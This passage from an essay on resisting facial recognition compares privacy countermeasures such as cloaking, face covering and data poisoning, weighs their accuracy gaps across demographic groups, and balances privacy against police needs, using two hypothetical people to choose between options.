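Training the extractor on equal numbers of people from each group did not remove the gap. Another training method narrowed it, but in one test accuracy for the worst-served group was only 55.2%, compared with 95.4% for an ordinary network. P can't make an operator adopt either method. *Fairly Private* (2023) likewise does not assume that the operator wants to be fair.

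The size of the gap is uncertain because the main experiments used FaceNet, an old extractor, and a small dataset with demographic labels from automatic classifiers. Even so, a tool's average success rate may overstate how well it protects Black users. They may also have more reason to avoid recognition, since the British inspectors reported that the police algorithm is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

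### Privacy and police work

A tool that hides a peaceful protester can also hide a violent suspect. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), facial recognition helps British police catch thousands of dangerous criminals a year. Wenger and colleagues say it can also help find missing children. The Home Office figure doesn't show how many of those criminals the police would have caught without it, but victims have an interest in searches that work.

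Accuracy alone doesn't answer the privacy objection, because a system that never made a mistake could still identify everyone at a demonstration. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) presents the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous whether or not it is accurate.

Much of the disagreement is about whether rules can prevent such uses. The British government plans a new law and an independent body that can enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). An effective body would meet part of the objection. Existing rules have not always been enough. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectors found some investigators didn't know a match was intelligence rather than evidence. In Kentucky, the detective's own department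 allowed matches only as leads, according to Osorio's complaint.

The choice of stage also affects this conflict. Cloaking holiday photos makes it harder to search scraped images but leaves custody and passport photos untouched. Covering one's face hinders both kinds of search. Someone who objects to Clearview but accepts searches of custody photos could reasonably choose cloaking, despite its weaknesses.

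### Choosing for two people

Suppose Ana has hundreds of old photos online and will attend one demonstration. Ben controls all his photos except those the government holds, and he wants years of protection. The table below applies the corrections and lists attacks separately even when they share a stage. It omits friction, which Ana and Ben have to judge for themselves.

| Attack | Lasts | Works despite old photos | Works without help | Spares others |
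|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the face (1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep photos offline (1) | Yes, unless one gets out | No | Only if friends cooperate | Yes |
| Hide from a detector (2a) | Not if the operator keeps the picture | Yes, for new pictures | Yes | Usually |
| Anonymise posted photos (2b) | Probably | No | Yes | Usually |
| Poison training images (3) | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not | Unknown |
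| Cloak posted photos (4) | Unlikely | Only against some systems | For one's own photos | Unknown |
| Alter the query (5) | Not if the operator keeps the picture | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

Because of Ana's old photos, she can't rely on keeping photos offline or anonymising new ones, and cloaking is a poor choice. Going by the original ratings, she would choose stage 5, the only one with broad coverage, but worn patterns often fail on real cameras, and the police could search their footage again later. Covering her face is better, if the law allows it and she covers enough. If she can't, a worn pattern might still help against a live system that keeps no footage.

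Ben doesn't need coverage. Hiding from today's detectors won't protect him for years, although the original ratings would favour stage 2 because it is promising on durability and doesn't require help or endanger others. He should keep his photos offline and use an anonymised picture where he doesn't need to look like himself. Cloaking makes sense only for photos he would post anyway, because each cloaked photo gives operators a reference that a later extractor may use. He also has to ask his friends not to post pictures of him. If one of them posts a clean photo with his name, he will need to cover his face on the occasions that matter, as Ana does.
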